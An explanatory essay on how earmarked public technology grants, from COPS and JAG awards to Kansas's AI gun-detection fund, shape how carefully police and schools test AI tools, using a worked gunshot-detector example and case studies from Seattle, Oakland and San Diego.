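# How earmarked public technology funds affect the evaluation of AI

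## What is an earmarked technology fund, and what would a rigorous evaluation of AI include?

An earmarked technology fund is public money that a recipient may spend only on acquiring or using a given kind of technology. Governments create such funds when they think that police departments, hospitals or public agencies adopt useful technology too slowly or cannot afford it from their ordinary budgets. The money has bought radios, cameras and electronic health records, and a growing share of it now buys artificial intelligence. In October 2026, for example, the US Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for new computer systems in federal agencies, made $83 million of new investments, some of it for AI agents (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). Recipients may test the technology less carefully because they cannot spend the money on other things. A police chief who cannot use a grant for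 officers or cars has one less reason to ask whether the technology works.

### The forms such money takes

In American politics, "earmark" usually has the narrower meaning of a sum that Congress directs to a named recipient. The Department of Justice uses it that way when it sorts its funding into formula grants, discretionary grants and congressional earmarks. The broader category also includes incentive payments and central modernisation funds. These forms differ mostly in who decides where the money goes.

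| Form | Who decides | Who spends | What the recipient reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula grant | Legislators, through a rule on amounts and recipients | State and local governments | Spending and progress, sometimes by way of the state |
| Competitive grant | The funding agency, after comparing applications | The winning applicants | Spending, progress and anything the grant conditions add |
| Incentive payment | Legislators and regulators, who set the requirements | The recipient, before the payment arrives | Proof or attestation of adoption or use |
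| Sum directed to a named recipient | The legislature | The named recipient | Spending and progress |
| Central modernisation fund | A board, choosing among agencies' proposals | The agency that made the proposal | Milestones, spending and savings |

A formula grant leaves officials very little to decide. The federal grant rules, in the eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), class such an award as non-discretionary because the agency has no power to exercise judgment over it. One example is the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG), which totalled $270.3 million in 2024. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program, 2024* (2025), statisticians start from each state's share of the population and its share of reported violent crime, weighted equally. States receive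 60 per cent of each allocation and local governments 40 per cent, under the rule in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *JAG Program Fact Sheet*. JAG is not strictly a technology fund, because it can pay for staff and training as well as equipment and information systems, as James and Bush (2025) explain in *The Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program*. A department that buys software with JAG money could have spent it on staff or training instead, which makes JAG a useful comparison for funds that don't allow that choice.

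Competitive grants give the funding agency the most room to ask questions. It publishes a funding notice with the purpose, the judging criteria and the restrictions, and then picks. In the procedure that the Office of Justice Programs' *Grants Process Overview* lays out, programme staff review every application, subject experts assess the competitive ones, and finance staff check the costs. The agency can also write special conditions into an award. (Official vocabulary is a little loose here: "discretionary" awards include some that nobody competed for, often because Congress directed the money.)

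The recipient of an incentive payment buys first and receives the money after showing that it has adopted or used the technology. The US government paid doctors and hospitals this way for using electronic health records. Incentive payments usually involve certification, in which an authorised body finds that a product meets set technical requirements, and attestation, which is the recipient's own statement that it has met the requirements for payment.

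Congress still directs large sums to named police departments. The COPS Office, the part of the Justice Department that supports community policing, expects to make 437 awards totaling $401,406,387, according to its funding notice for the *FY 2026 COPS Technology and Equipment Program* (2026). The average award would be about $919,000. Only recipients on Congress's list may apply. The list in the office's *FY 2026 COPS Technology and Equipment Program (TEP) Application Resource Guide* (2026) includes $24,000 for a sheriff's "technology upgrades" in Logan County, Kansas, $20 million for communication equipment in Kentucky, and $431,000 for gunshot detection in Mesa, Arizona.

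A central modernisation fund works more like an investment committee inside government. In July 2026, the Technology Modernization Fund (2026) invited federal agencies to send short proposals for "shovel-ready" projects that would speed up the adoption of AI. Experts vet the proposals before the fund's board considers them. Congress has to renew such a fund's authority. GAO (2026), the congressional audit office, reported that the fund's authority was due to lapse at the end of September 2026. A stopgap law then extended it, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

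### Three kinds of scrutiny

Scrutiny of an AI tool covers at least three separate things: whether to buy the tool at all, whether it works, and what the buyer reports to the funder and the public. A fund can weaken one of these while strengthening another, so it may not make recipients simply more or less careful.

In the COPS Office programme, for example, Congress has already written "gunshot detection" next to Mesa's name by the time the city applies, and the office first checks that the applicant's legal name matches the list. Anyone weighing gunshot detection against other uses of the $431,000 has to do so earlier, when somebody requests the money. Yet some of the programme's controls on buying are tighter than a city might impose on itself. The police chief and the mayor, or their equivalents, must both sign the application, the programme will not pay for facial recognition, and the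 office must approve purchases above $350,000 made without competition.

Reporting is stricter still, with a financial report due every quarter and a performance report every six months. The COPS Office can suspend the money if these are late or incomplete. It "strongly" encourages an independent assessment of whether the technology works but does not require one. The office reserves the right to evaluate selected recipients, but otherwise it judges success from recipients' own reports and data. A city could therefore file every report on time for two years without learning whether its detector works.

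The Technology Modernization Fund puts more of its effort into the decision to buy. Proposals compete, and each must include a reliable estimate of cost savings, according to government guidance described by GAO. An opinion piece in Government Executive (2026) praises the checks that follow, in which officials review milestones, changes of scope and transfers of money. These checks help control cost and delay, but they would catch a late project more readily than one that finishes on time and helps nobody. However, the fund's 2026 call favours proposals that use data to measure effects on productivity and service.

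Money can also go to testing. The British Home Office is funding a national centre called PoliceAI, whose laboratory is to test and benchmark commercial products for UK policing, according to Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing*. A police force that relies on the centre might do less testing of its own and still know more about the product.

### Levels of evidence

"Tested" can mean anything from a demonstration at a trade fair to a randomised trial. An invented case illustrates the levels in between. Suppose a city wins a grant for a gunshot detector, a network of microphones with software that classifies loud sounds and alerts the police dispatcher. The grant will cover 12 of the city's 24 most violent districts.

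The city starts with the 97 per cent accuracy that the vendor promises in its brochure. Nobody at city hall knows which sounds the company used or who labelled them. In *Technology, Trust, and Taxpayer Dollars*, a 2026 Police Chief Magazine guide to buying police technology, Matthew Barter and Ian Adams warn that many vendor claims would not survive even minimal scrutiny.

A laboratory benchmark is better evidence than a brochure. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls this stage verification in its *Validation and verification*, and advises testing on data the developers did not use in training. Suppose an independent laboratory plays the software 5,000 recordings of gunfire and 5,000 of fireworks, backfiring cars and slammed doors. The software flags 4,750 of the gunshots and 100 of the other sounds, so it has classified 9,650 of the 10,000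 sounds correctly, which is close to what the brochure claimed.

Local validation is a check of the tool on the data of the organisation that will use it, and the College of Policing requires it for all machine-learning tools, however much testing others have done. Hospitals that buy diagnostic AI face the same step. The arithmetic shows why it matters. Half the laboratory's sounds were gunfire. In the 12 districts, suppose the microphones pick up 20,000 loud bangs a year and only 200 are gunfire. Two measures now count: recall, the share of real gunshots that the software flags, and precision, the share of alerts that are real gunshots. If *r* is recall, *f* the share of harmless bangs that set off an alert, and *p* the share of all bangs that are gunfire, then

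precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the laboratory, *r* was 0.95, *f* was 0.02 and *p* was 0.5, which gives a precision of 98 per cent. If *p* falls to 0.01 while *r* and *f* stay the same, the same software's precision drops to 32 per cent, so about two in three alerts are false.

Real streets also have echoes, so suppose the city runs the detector there for a trial period without sending anyone out, fires test shots at known places, and has analysts label a sample of recordings by ear. They find that recall is 85 per cent and that 5 per cent of harmless bangs set off an alert. Over a year that means 170 true alerts and 990 false ones, a precision of about 15 per cent. Overall accuracy is still 95 per cent, but a detector that was switched off would score 99 per cent. For this reason, the College of Policing tells forces not to use accuracy for rare events. It also advises a bias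 audit, which compares the tool's errors across groups of people. For a gunshot detector, comparing errors across neighbourhoods would serve a similar purpose.

To measure the detector's effect on decisions, the city also has to track what officers do with the alerts. Suppose they respond to all 1,160 alerts in the year and find a victim, a witness or a bullet casing at 70. A resident had already phoned about 50 of those, so the detector led police to 20 confirmed shootings that they would otherwise have missed. If each response takes two officers half an hour, that is 1,160 officer-hours, or 58 for each additional shooting. The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* lists the work of acting on a tool's output among the costs to count before buying. Its *Impact evaluation* adds a check on how people use the tool, including whether they simply accept its output. Officers might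 well start responding more slowly after a few months of finding nothing at most alerts.

The last level is the effect on outcomes, and measuring it requires a comparison group. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, treats this separately from technical benchmarking and notes that evaluators had carried out few such studies. It recommends considering experiments first, because officials can control who gets access to a digital tool and when. They can randomly assign access, its timing, or encouragement to use the tool.

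Our city has money to put detectors in half its violent districts, so it chooses them by lot. Before the trial starts, it decides to measure the outcome by the number of people hospitals treat for gunshot wounds. Recorded gunfire would be a bad measure because the detector itself adds to the record. Over the year, injuries fall from 40 to 36 in the districts with microphones and from 41 to 37 in the districts without them. The detector makes no visible difference, although the 10 per cent fall in the districts with microphones would look impressive if a brochure reported it alone.

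Even this result is uncertain, because with numbers so small, chance alone would produce a gap of nine or more injuries between two identical sets of districts in roughly one year in three. The result is consistent with a detector that has no benefit or one with a modest benefit that the trial had too few districts to detect. UK government guidance lists sample size among the conditions for a feasible experiment. Where random assignment is impossible, the guidance offers other designs, such as comparing the change over time in places with the tool to the change in similar places without it. This comparison needs data from before the roll-out, which a city may not have if it plans the evaluation only after switching the system on.

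An evaluation's conclusion can depend on which outcome it measures. Barter and Adams make this point about real gunshot detectors, which research suggests are unlikely to reduce gun homicides much on their own but may still speed up notification and help police recover evidence. A city that wanted shell casings for its detectives could renew the contract based on the invented trial, but it should set that aim before the injury figures come in. The guide in Police Chief Magazine advises agencies to define success before the pilot and keep the criteria fixed.

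A rigorous evaluation tests an AI tool where it is used, with a comparison group and outcome measures chosen in advance, and is run by someone with no stake in the result. That independence is hard to arrange. The College of Policing recommends that forces consider an independent evaluator for higher-risk tools, such as a local university, and names public bodies that might pay. It also suggests asking the supplier to fund the study, arguing that a good evaluation will help sales. This may be the only money available, but it comes from a party with a stake in the result, so a force that accepts it would want the evaluator to be free to publish unfavourable results.

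### Why a test can expire

The figures above all apply to one version of the software. Suppose that in the second year the supplier sends an update that makes the detector more sensitive. Recall rises from 85 to 95 per cent, which the supplier can truthfully call an improvement. But the share of harmless bangs that set off an alert also rises, from 5 to 8 per cent. The city now gets 1,774 alerts a year, up from 1,160, and only about one in nine is gunfire. The old validation report no longer describes the software in use. An update could also make the tool better than the report suggests, but the city cannot tell without a new test.

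The College's remedy is to lock the tool before real-world testing, so that developers can keep improving a copy in the background but must test each new version. Once a force has adopted a tool, College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) recommends watching for suppliers' upgrades, setting thresholds that trigger human review and retesting, and retesting at regular intervals even when nothing has crossed a threshold. Regular retesting matters because performance can slip without an update. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a building site opens beside a microphone. In concept drift, the link between the input and the right answer changes, as when a sound that used to mean gunfire now more often means a new kind of firework.

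The UK government asks evaluators to consider whether their findings will hold as users change their behaviour. It also asks them to state which AI model they tested and how people used it, which lets later buyers see whether an old result applies to the product on sale.

A grant can end before the evaluation is finished. Awards under the COPS Office programme run for 24 months, and the recipient then files a closeout report. If the supplier changes the software in the third year, the city will need another reason to test it again and another source of money.

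## Why might money reserved for new technology weaken scrutiny?

Before paying for a test, a city can compare the price of the test with the money it expects to lose by buying a tool that doesn't work. A grant for the tool reduces that expected loss but usually doesn't change the price of the test, so the city has less reason to test. Deadlines, vendors and the wording of the fund's terms can make careless buying even more likely.

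### A city decides whether to test

Suppose a tool costs $500,000 and has a 40 per cent chance of being useless, and that a $60,000 test before purchase always identifies a useless tool. A city that pays the full price expects the test to save it 40 per cent of $500,000, or $200,000, so it tests.

Now suppose a grant covers 90 per cent of the price. The city has only $50,000 of its own at stake, so it expects the $60,000 test to save it only $20,000. Even diligent and honest officials would therefore skip the test. But if the tool were useless, the taxpayers who fund the grant would lose the other $450,000. For the public as a whole, the test would still save $200,000 on average, or $140,000 after subtracting its cost.

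If *s* is the share of the price that the city pays, *p* the chance that the tool is useless, *C* its price and *T* the cost of the test, the city tests when

*spC* > *T*.

With these numbers *s* has to be above 0.3, so the city stops testing once the grant covers 70 per cent of the price.

| Who pays | City's expected saving from the test | City's cost for the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
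| City pays for everything | $200,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Grant pays half of the tool | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Grant pays 90% of the tool | $20,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Grant pays 90% of the tool and 90% of the test | $20,000 | $6,000 | Yes |

The last row matters most for designing a fund. When the grant pays the same share of the tool and the test, *s* cancels out and the city faces the same choice as the public. A subsidy weakens scrutiny when it covers the purchase but not the test, which is the reasoning behind evaluation set-asides.

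The example leaves out the staff time a bad tool wastes and the embarrassment it may cause the mayor, both of which would make a city more careful. If the city put the expected harm at more than $100,000, it would test even with the 90 per cent grant. Answering alerts from the invented gunshot detector described earlier would take about $139,000 of officer time over two years, at $60 an hour. But the officers are already on the payroll, so a city may never count their hours as a cost of the detector.

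### Money with no other use

The example also assumes that the city gives up nothing of value when it spends the grant's $450,000 on a useless tool. That is true of a narrow earmark but not of a flexible grant such as JAG. Even limited flexibility could give the city a reason to test. In the example, testing is worthwhile if the city can spend the grant on something else that it values at more than about 22 cents on the dollar.

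Recipients of a narrow fund would probably ask whether a product qualifies and spend little time on whether they need it. They would seldom turn the money down, and they would buy things that are low priorities for them.

Kansas created a fund of this kind in 2025, with $10 million for software that looks for visible guns in school security camera footage. The legislature dropped a popular programme of general school-security grants at the same time, according to The Lawrence Times' *Kansas looking at three bidders for $10 million contract relying on AI* (2025). Pat Pettey, a Democratic state senator, complained that this left schools with no option except the new programme. Jason Stoddard, who chairs a national council of school safety directors, had made a related objection to an earlier Kansas bill. He called AI weapons detection "absolutely wonderful" but doubted that it was the priority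 for 95 per cent of American schools (Lieb and Hanna, *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states*, Associated Press, 2024). A Kansas district that would rather have better door locks could not buy them with this money.

Kristey Williams, a Republican who supported the fund, said in KCUR's *Kansas wants to use AI to spot guns in schools* (2025) that no school has to take part and that the state need not spend what schools don't use. That is true, and it protects the state budget, but a district that declines gets nothing in return.

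### The flypaper effect

All of this depends on the earmark changing what recipients buy. A city that already planned to spend $500,000 on detectors could accept a detector grant, cut its own detector budget by the same amount and spend the savings on street repairs. The earmark would then have very little effect on the city's detector purchases.

In standard economic theory, a grant makes a community richer, so its government should respond much as it would if residents' incomes had risen by a similar amount. Studies from the late 1960s onwards found that grants raise public spending by much more than that. *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008) reports that an extra dollar of residents' income raised local public spending by 2 to 5 cents, while an extra dollar of grants raised it by 30 cents to a full dollar. The effect's name comes from the economist Arthur Okun, who remarked that money seems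 to stick where it hits.

The effect also appears in spending on narrow purposes. In one study that Inman reviews, each dollar that US states received from a legal settlement with the tobacco industry raised their spending on tobacco control by about 20 cents, while a dollar of extra income had roughly no effect on it. That is a large share for a small programme, though most of the money went elsewhere.

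How long the extra spending lasts is less clear. Inman describes a study of federal education aid in which school districts spent all of an increase in the first year, but after three years had returned most of it to residents through lower local taxes. Helm and Stuhler (2024) found in *The Dynamic Response of Municipal Budgets* that German municipalities took up to five years to adjust their spending to extra revenue and more than a decade to adjust their taxes. They suggest that the flypaper effect may occur only in the short run. The short run may be what matters for technology grants, because an award often lasts only two years. A city buying its first gun-detection system also probably has no existing budget for such systems to cut.

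Some of the measured effect may come from which governments get the money. If governments compete for grants, those that most want a service will try hardest to win them, and would have spent more on it anyway. These studies also measure spending, so they make it plausible that a technology grant leads to purchases that would not otherwise happen, but they don't show that governments scrutinize those purchases less.

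### Deadlines

Grants usually expire, and recipients lose any money they haven't spent by the deadline. One would expect purchases to bunch up before the deadline, with fewer bidders, less testing and worse results.

The best evidence comes from US federal agencies, most of which must commit their annual budgets by 30 September or lose what is left. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week before it. A former procurement officer on the West Coast described getting a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September from the East Coast, where the fiscal year had just ended, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left.

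The two economists used government ratings of 686 major IT projects, worth $130 billion, to test whether the late purchases were worse. The ratings run from 0 to 10 and combine cost, punctuality and the judgment of each agency's chief information officer. Projects begun in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. (The paper's abstract loosely describes this as 2.2 to 5.6 times "more likely to be below the central value".) Of the money in last-week projects, 48.7 per cent was in projects rated below the central value, against 8.6 per cent for the rest of the year. When each project is counted once, the figures were 10.6 and 5.7 per cent. Year-end projects did worse on both measures, but a few huge ones account for much of the gap measured by money.

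Liebman and Mahoney found that the drop in ratings was about as large when they compared projects from the same office, which suggests that the drop isn't simply due to bad contracting by offices that leave things until September. They also found that the share of competitive contracts with a single bidder rose by 1.7 percentage points in the last week, from a base of 20 per cent, as one would expect if officials had too little time to attract bids.

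The Department of Justice, which has special permission to carry some unspent money forward for later IT projects, showed neither the year-end rush in spending nor the drop in project quality. Only 3.4 per cent of its IT spending came in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 12.1 per cent at other agencies. This is good evidence that the deadline causes the rush. The evidence on quality is much weaker, because the department had just 15 projects in the data and only one from the last week, which received the department's highest rating.

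So deadlines seem to produce hurried and worse purchases. It is uncertain how far this applies to grants. The agencies were spending their own budgets, and nobody recorded whether they had tested what they bought. Year-end projects also did not score significantly worse on cost or punctuality. The finding that they were worse rests on the information officers' overall judgment of how well a project was going, which may not show whether the finished system helps anyone. A city with an expiring technology grant could do worse than these agencies because it has fewer things to spend the money on, or better if it had to choose a product when it applied, long before the deadline.

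Under the Kansas school fund's deadlines, a district that spent a term testing the software would have risked its place in the queue. The law required the attorney general's office to have the software installed by the end of December 2025 and working by the end of February 2026. By late November the office had three bids but no contract. Applications opened in January on a first-come, first-served basis (Kaminski, 2026, *Kobach opens up funding for AI gun detection software*). A school that misses its invoice deadline automatically loses the award, and the money goes to the next school on the waiting list (Kansas Attorney General, *Kansas Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Grant Program*).

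### Who checks, and who pays for it

When one organisation pays for technology that another will use, each can assume that the other has checked it. The funder may think that the police or the school knows its own needs, while the recipient may think that the government is unlikely to pay for something that doesn't work. If this happens often, purchases will have documented approval from both organisations even though neither has tested the technology.

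Kansas districts have some grounds for trusting the state, which chose the vendor. Its request for bids required the software to catch at least 90 per cent of visible guns, with no more than 5 per cent false positives, according to The Sentinel's *AI gun detection software coming to Kansas schools* (2025). (Such a limit needs a denominator. Five per cent of alerts would be a demanding standard, while 5 per cent of all gun-free images would swamp any control room.)

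The winner was ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company. Its software sends suspicious images to the company's staff, who decide whether to alert the school and the police. ZeroEyes told KCUR that the frequency of its false alerts was not a number "that we put out there". In Clute, Texas, a school went into lockdown after the company's software and then one of its staff mistook a shadowy shape for a gun. ZeroEyes may have given Kansas officials figures in confidence, but a district that has not seen them is relying on the state to have checked, and would need to ask what the state did to check.

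An official label can create the same false comfort. Several states' gun-detection laws and bills favoured products that the Department of Homeland Security had designated as anti-terrorism technology. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said lawmakers who wrote such criteria were making sure they got "a vetted technology". But the designation comes from a 2002 law that protects companies from liability. Ross Wilburn, a Democratic legislator in Iowa, argued that its purpose was to encourage companies to develop technology, not to favour one of them. A school would still want to know how the software performs on its own cameras.

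A recipient that realises nobody has tested the technology still has to pay for a test. If the grant covers only the technology, the money must come from the same budget as salaries and repairs, which will often take priority.

The incentive changes when the grant runs out. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant paid for the first year of a licence-plate camera system, after which the city owed about $39,000 a year, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns against police surveillance. Because a city pays the whole bill at renewal, one would expect it to ask harder questions. But by then the police may depend on the system, and the city may have no data from before it was installed to compare against.

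### Help with the application

Flock Safety, the company that makes Sumner's cameras, also helps police find grants to buy them. Its *How Law Enforcement Agencies Are Funding Modern Technology Without Breaking the Budget* advertises free help through Lexipol, a company that also writes policies for police departments. The service includes grant research, alerts about new grants and feedback on the application, according to Police1's *Get Help With Grant Funding for Flock*. Flock has also invited New York police departments to a webinar about a $50 million state grant, with a Lexipol grant specialist among the speakers, about two weeks before applications were due.

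This is common practice in the industry. Motorola Solutions' *Funding your mission* offers similar help with grants for radios, video and command centres, also through Lexipol. Police1 lists programmes named after companies that sell helmets, mobile computers and equipment for identifying narcotics.

An application that begins this way starts with a product, such as licence-plate cameras, and the department then has to describe a problem that the product would solve. Such applications would probably say little about alternatives and resemble each other across cities, which could be tested by comparing them. EFF goes further and argues that grant assistance lets police chiefs fast-track surveillance while checks by residents, councils and purchasing rules get weaker. The vendors' offers do not establish that. They show companies giving advice and feedback, but they don't show that companies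 write the applications or that departments that accept help test less. The experience of Seattle, Oakland and San Diego is better evidence of what happens to local review.

There is also a decent case for the service, because a department with 15 officers has nobody whose job is to find grants, and without help the money would go to large departments that employ grant writers. But the company providing the help gains from the sale, so it is unlikely to give the department reasons to buy something else.

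### A fund that fits one product

The 2025 fund was the Kansas legislature's second attempt to pay for gun detection. In 2024 it passed a budget measure that would have let schools spend up to $5 million of security grants on detection software that met a long list of criteria, which the governor's veto message reproduces (Kansas Secretary of State, *2024 Session Laws of Kansas*, 2024). The software had to have a patent, customers in at least 30 states and the federal anti-terrorism designation, and it had to recognise at least 300 subclassifications of firearm. The list set no limit on missed guns or false alarms.

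Lieb and Hanna reported that only ZeroEyes met all the criteria, which it had promoted to the lawmakers writing the budget. One legislator had first proposed naming the company outright. A competitor, Omnilert, had its product in hundreds of schools but in fewer than 30 states, and it had no patent yet. ZeroEyes also appeared to be the only company that qualified under laws in Michigan and Utah and under bills passed in Florida and Iowa. Alaimo denied that the company paid legislators to write it into bills. Williams, who led the responsible Kansas House committee, defended the criteria, arguing that children's safety could not wait for ordinary bidding.

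Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the provision in May 2024, calling it a "no-bid contract". The following month, Missouri's Republican governor vetoed a $2.5 million programme that ZeroEyes had supported, according to ABC News' *Missouri governor vetoes school safety initiative to fund gun-detection surveillance systems*.

When only one product qualifies for a fund, the buyer has no rival bids to compare and the seller has little reason to cut the price or disclose awkward figures. The criteria are also likely to describe the product's features and include little about its performance, as the 2024 list does. A school can learn something about the company from a patent and customers in 30 states, but almost nothing about how often the software is wrong.

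Kelly let the 2025 fund stand because it required competitive bidding. The dispute seems to have been worthwhile even though ZeroEyes beat the two other bidders, because this time the state asked for a minimum detection rate and a maximum rate of false positives. One advantage of the 2024 plan was that it would have made districts match the state's money dollar for dollar. In the worked example, a city that pays half the price has enough at stake to want a test.

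### When a grant adds scrutiny

Earmarked money can sometimes increase scrutiny instead. A police chief with room in the budget may be able to buy a tool without writing down what it is for. An applicant for a competitive grant usually has to describe the problem, justify the cost and say how it will judge success, and outside reviewers then compare its answers with those of other applicants. This could well be more scrutiny than the city would have applied itself, although it is less useful if the vendor supplied the answers.

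A grant also makes no difference to testing when a purchase is too small to justify a test. In the worked example, a $60,000 test is not worthwhile for a tool that costs less than $150,000, even if the city pays for everything itself. Many local purchases cost less than that, including Sumner's first year of cameras, so a city would buy them untested with or without the 90 per cent grant.

The funder is in a better position than any one town to pay for a test, because many towns may be applying to buy the same tool. Suppose the tool costs $50,000 and has a 40 per cent chance of being useless, so each purchase wastes $20,000 on average. A $60,000 test would cost one town more than it could save. If four towns are about to buy the tool, their combined expected waste is $80,000, and a single shared test is worth paying for. With 40 towns, the expected waste is $800,000. The towns may not know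 about one another, but the funder has all their applications.

A grant can also cover a university evaluator's fee. Few small police departments or rural school districts employ anyone who could design a trial, so this gives them a test they could not have afforded on their own. Each town would still need local validation, but that is much less work than starting with only the vendor's marketing material.

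## Did federal grants let police acquire technology without review?

Federal grants let police acquire technology without meaningful review in at least three American cities. In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016), Catherine Crump, a law professor at Berkeley, describes how agencies in Seattle, Oakland and San Diego acquired surveillance systems that elected officials had not heard of or had not understood.

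Most of the money came from programmes that Congress created or expanded after the attacks of September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security awarded $8.4 billion between 2003 and 2014 through its Urban Areas Security Initiative, which helps large cities prepare for terrorism, and nearly $2.9 billion from 2002 onwards through its Port Security Grant Program. No law or regulation governing these programmes required local elected officials to help choose the equipment.

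### Seattle's drone and camera network

In 2008 Seattle's council passed an ordinance authorising the police chief to accept about $3.6 million from the Urban Areas Security Initiative, for the stated purpose of training first responders. In 2010 the police spent about $82,500 of the grant, a little over 2 per cent, on a surveillance drone that was not mentioned in the ordinance. Council members learned about the drone from the press in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued the Federal Aviation Administration for a list of authorised drone users.

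The Seattle police drone weighed just over two pounds, flew for about ten minutes, had the zoom of an ordinary pocket camera and was too loud to follow anyone secretly. Council member Mike O'Brien wondered aloud whether it was a toy or a useful tool, a question a council would normally want to settle before the purchase. The Seattle Times complained that the police had bought it before setting "requirements for rigorous performance reviews". The mayor ended the programme in February 2013, a day after an angry public hearing. Seattle then gave the drone to Los Angeles, where public opposition kept it on the ground.

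The council did vote on the next system, but the police had described it misleadingly. In 2011 Homeland Security awarded Seattle nearly $5 million in port security money for a mesh network, a set of linked wireless nodes that would carry emergency communications and video from 30 new cameras. Police officials told the council that the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline, and the council unanimously accepted the money in May 2012. The police also put cameras in parts of downtown where many people lived and there were no port facilities. The mayor refused to turn on the network without more public discussion, and reporters later found that it could track anyone carrying a wi-fi device. In 2014 his successor, Ed Murray, said of federal money that "we go after the money, maybe without thinking through whether we actually want" the equipment.

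In 2013 the council passed the country's first ordinance requiring city departments to get council approval before acquiring surveillance equipment. A department has to explain where and how it will use the equipment, how it will protect privacy and who will see the data. Crump lists no requirement to show that the equipment works. The ordinance also exempts equipment that police use temporarily in some investigations, and it doesn't cover software. More than two years later the police had not brought any purchases to the council under the ordinance, and Crump could not tell whether they were buying less or using the exemptions.

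### Oakland's two minutes

Oakland's staff told the city council about the Domain Awareness Center early, in a memorandum sent in 2009, three days before the deadline for port security grant applications. The Center would combine feeds from surveillance systems that the city and its port already had. The idea seems to have come from the funder, since federal administrators had said they would favour projects with strong regional coordination.

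In July 2010 the staff asked the council's public safety committee for permission to accept $2.9 million. The committee agreed unanimously in under two minutes, without asking a question. The full council then approved the item along with 64 others on its consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial business that members pass in a single vote. Crump attributes this to council members' lack of time and expertise. The source of the money may also have mattered, because it is easier to approve an item that brings in money than one that spends it.

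In 2013 the staff asked for up to $2 million more to connect further sources, such as school cameras. This time committee member Dan Kalb asked whether all the cameras were on port property. The city's emergency manager replied that the centre would also take in any existing city cameras. Kalb asked whether those were at least near the port and got no direct answer, but the committee approved the money unanimously.

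However, about a dozen residents spoke against the centre at the next council meeting, and 50 people came to a meeting two weeks later. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency had just begun to appear, which Crump thinks may help explain why a project that nobody opposed in 2010 had become so unpopular. Libby Schaaf, a council member who later became mayor, said, "If we do not approve this money tonight, we jeopardize losing valuable resources." The council could have waited another month if it had been spending its own money, but it added privacy safeguards and accepted the grant.

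Eight months later, the staff had still not drafted the privacy policy the council had ordered. The centre now had 40 city traffic cameras, although the emergency manager had told the council the previous summer that the city had only four or five. Crump could not establish whether one figure was wrong or the city had added cameras since then. In March 2014, 149 people asked to speak, and a closely divided council restricted the centre to the port and disconnected the traffic cameras. A citizens' task force met with the staff dozens of times and wrote a privacy policy, which the council adopted unanimously in 2015. Oakland later set up a permanent privacy commission.

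### San Diego's facial recognition

In 2007 the Justice Department gave $418,000 to the Automated Regional Justice Information System (ARJIS), which shares data among law enforcement agencies in the San Diego area. Few residents had heard of ARJIS, which belongs to an association of local governments that deals mostly with transport and housing. The grant came from a research programme for "information-led policing", and ARJIS used it to develop a system that lets an officer photograph someone in the street and compare the face with local booking photos.

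Officers appear to have started using the system in 2011. In November 2013, EFF and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation, revealed that 25 agencies were using it. Members of the association's board said they had been only dimly aware of it. The committee that oversaw ARJIS had nine voting members from law enforcement and six elected officials, but a subcommittee of police chiefs and sheriffs held most of the real power. Ron Roberts, a board member, said it "would have taken years of research" to work out from the budgets what the money was buying.

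San Diego's technical checks were more thorough than any Crump reports from Seattle or Oakland. ARJIS consulted the FBI's biometrics centre and local users, sent questionnaires to vendors, visited them and watched demonstrations. These checks fall short of local validation, and Crump gives no error rates. Elected officials had almost no say over whether to buy a tool, but specialists chose it with some care, under a grant programme partly meant for testing and evaluation.

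After the publicity, the board required ARJIS to get its approval for federal grant applications. A review had recommended giving elected officials a 6–5 majority on the committee, but police chiefs objected and the board settled on 6–6. In February 2015 it also adopted a policy that limited when officers could use facial recognition and required them to delete the photos within 24 hours. By then about 800 people in 28 agencies had registered to use the system.

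### Would the cities have been more careful with their own money?

Crump warns that her cases cannot support causal claims. She chose them because a lot of information was available, and in each one a news outlet or non-profit had already uncovered a purchase made without consultation. Her selection therefore left out cities whose councils had carefully examined a grant-funded tool. A 2014 White House review found that local elected officials often had no part in deciding what equipment their police acquired, which is some reason to think the problem extended beyond her cases. But the review doesn't establish that officials were more involved when the city paid.

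Seattle's park cameras come closer to a comparison, because Crump mentions no federal grant for them. In 2008 the police switched on three cameras in Cal Anderson Park without telling the council. The council had barred them from using certain funds for cameras, so they used other money, whose source Crump does not trace. Council members were upset but agreed to try cameras in three more parks for 21 months to see whether crime fell. The city spent about $406,000 installing the cameras. A city auditor found no evidence that they had reduced crime, and the council ordered their removal.

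The trial had weaknesses. Budget cuts meant the city could maintain the cameras only in Cal Anderson Park, and the auditor's failure to find evidence of an effect does not show that there was none. But the trial had an end date, a chosen outcome to measure and an examiner from outside the police, and the council acted on the result. Crump reports nothing similar for the drone or the mesh network.

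The police had just embarrassed the council in Cal Anderson Park, which gave Seattle a reason to test the cameras besides the fact that it was paying for them. Those first cameras also suggest that what matters is whether the police have money the council doesn't control. A federal grant is one source of such money, and a council that approves the grant without asking what the police will buy has given up most of its control.

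### Records of what the grants bought

The Justice Department has some data on how common such purchases are. According to Crump, its figures for the 2012 programme year of JAG, the formula grant described earlier, showed that 113 state and local governments had used the money for licence-plate readers and 371 for video equipment.

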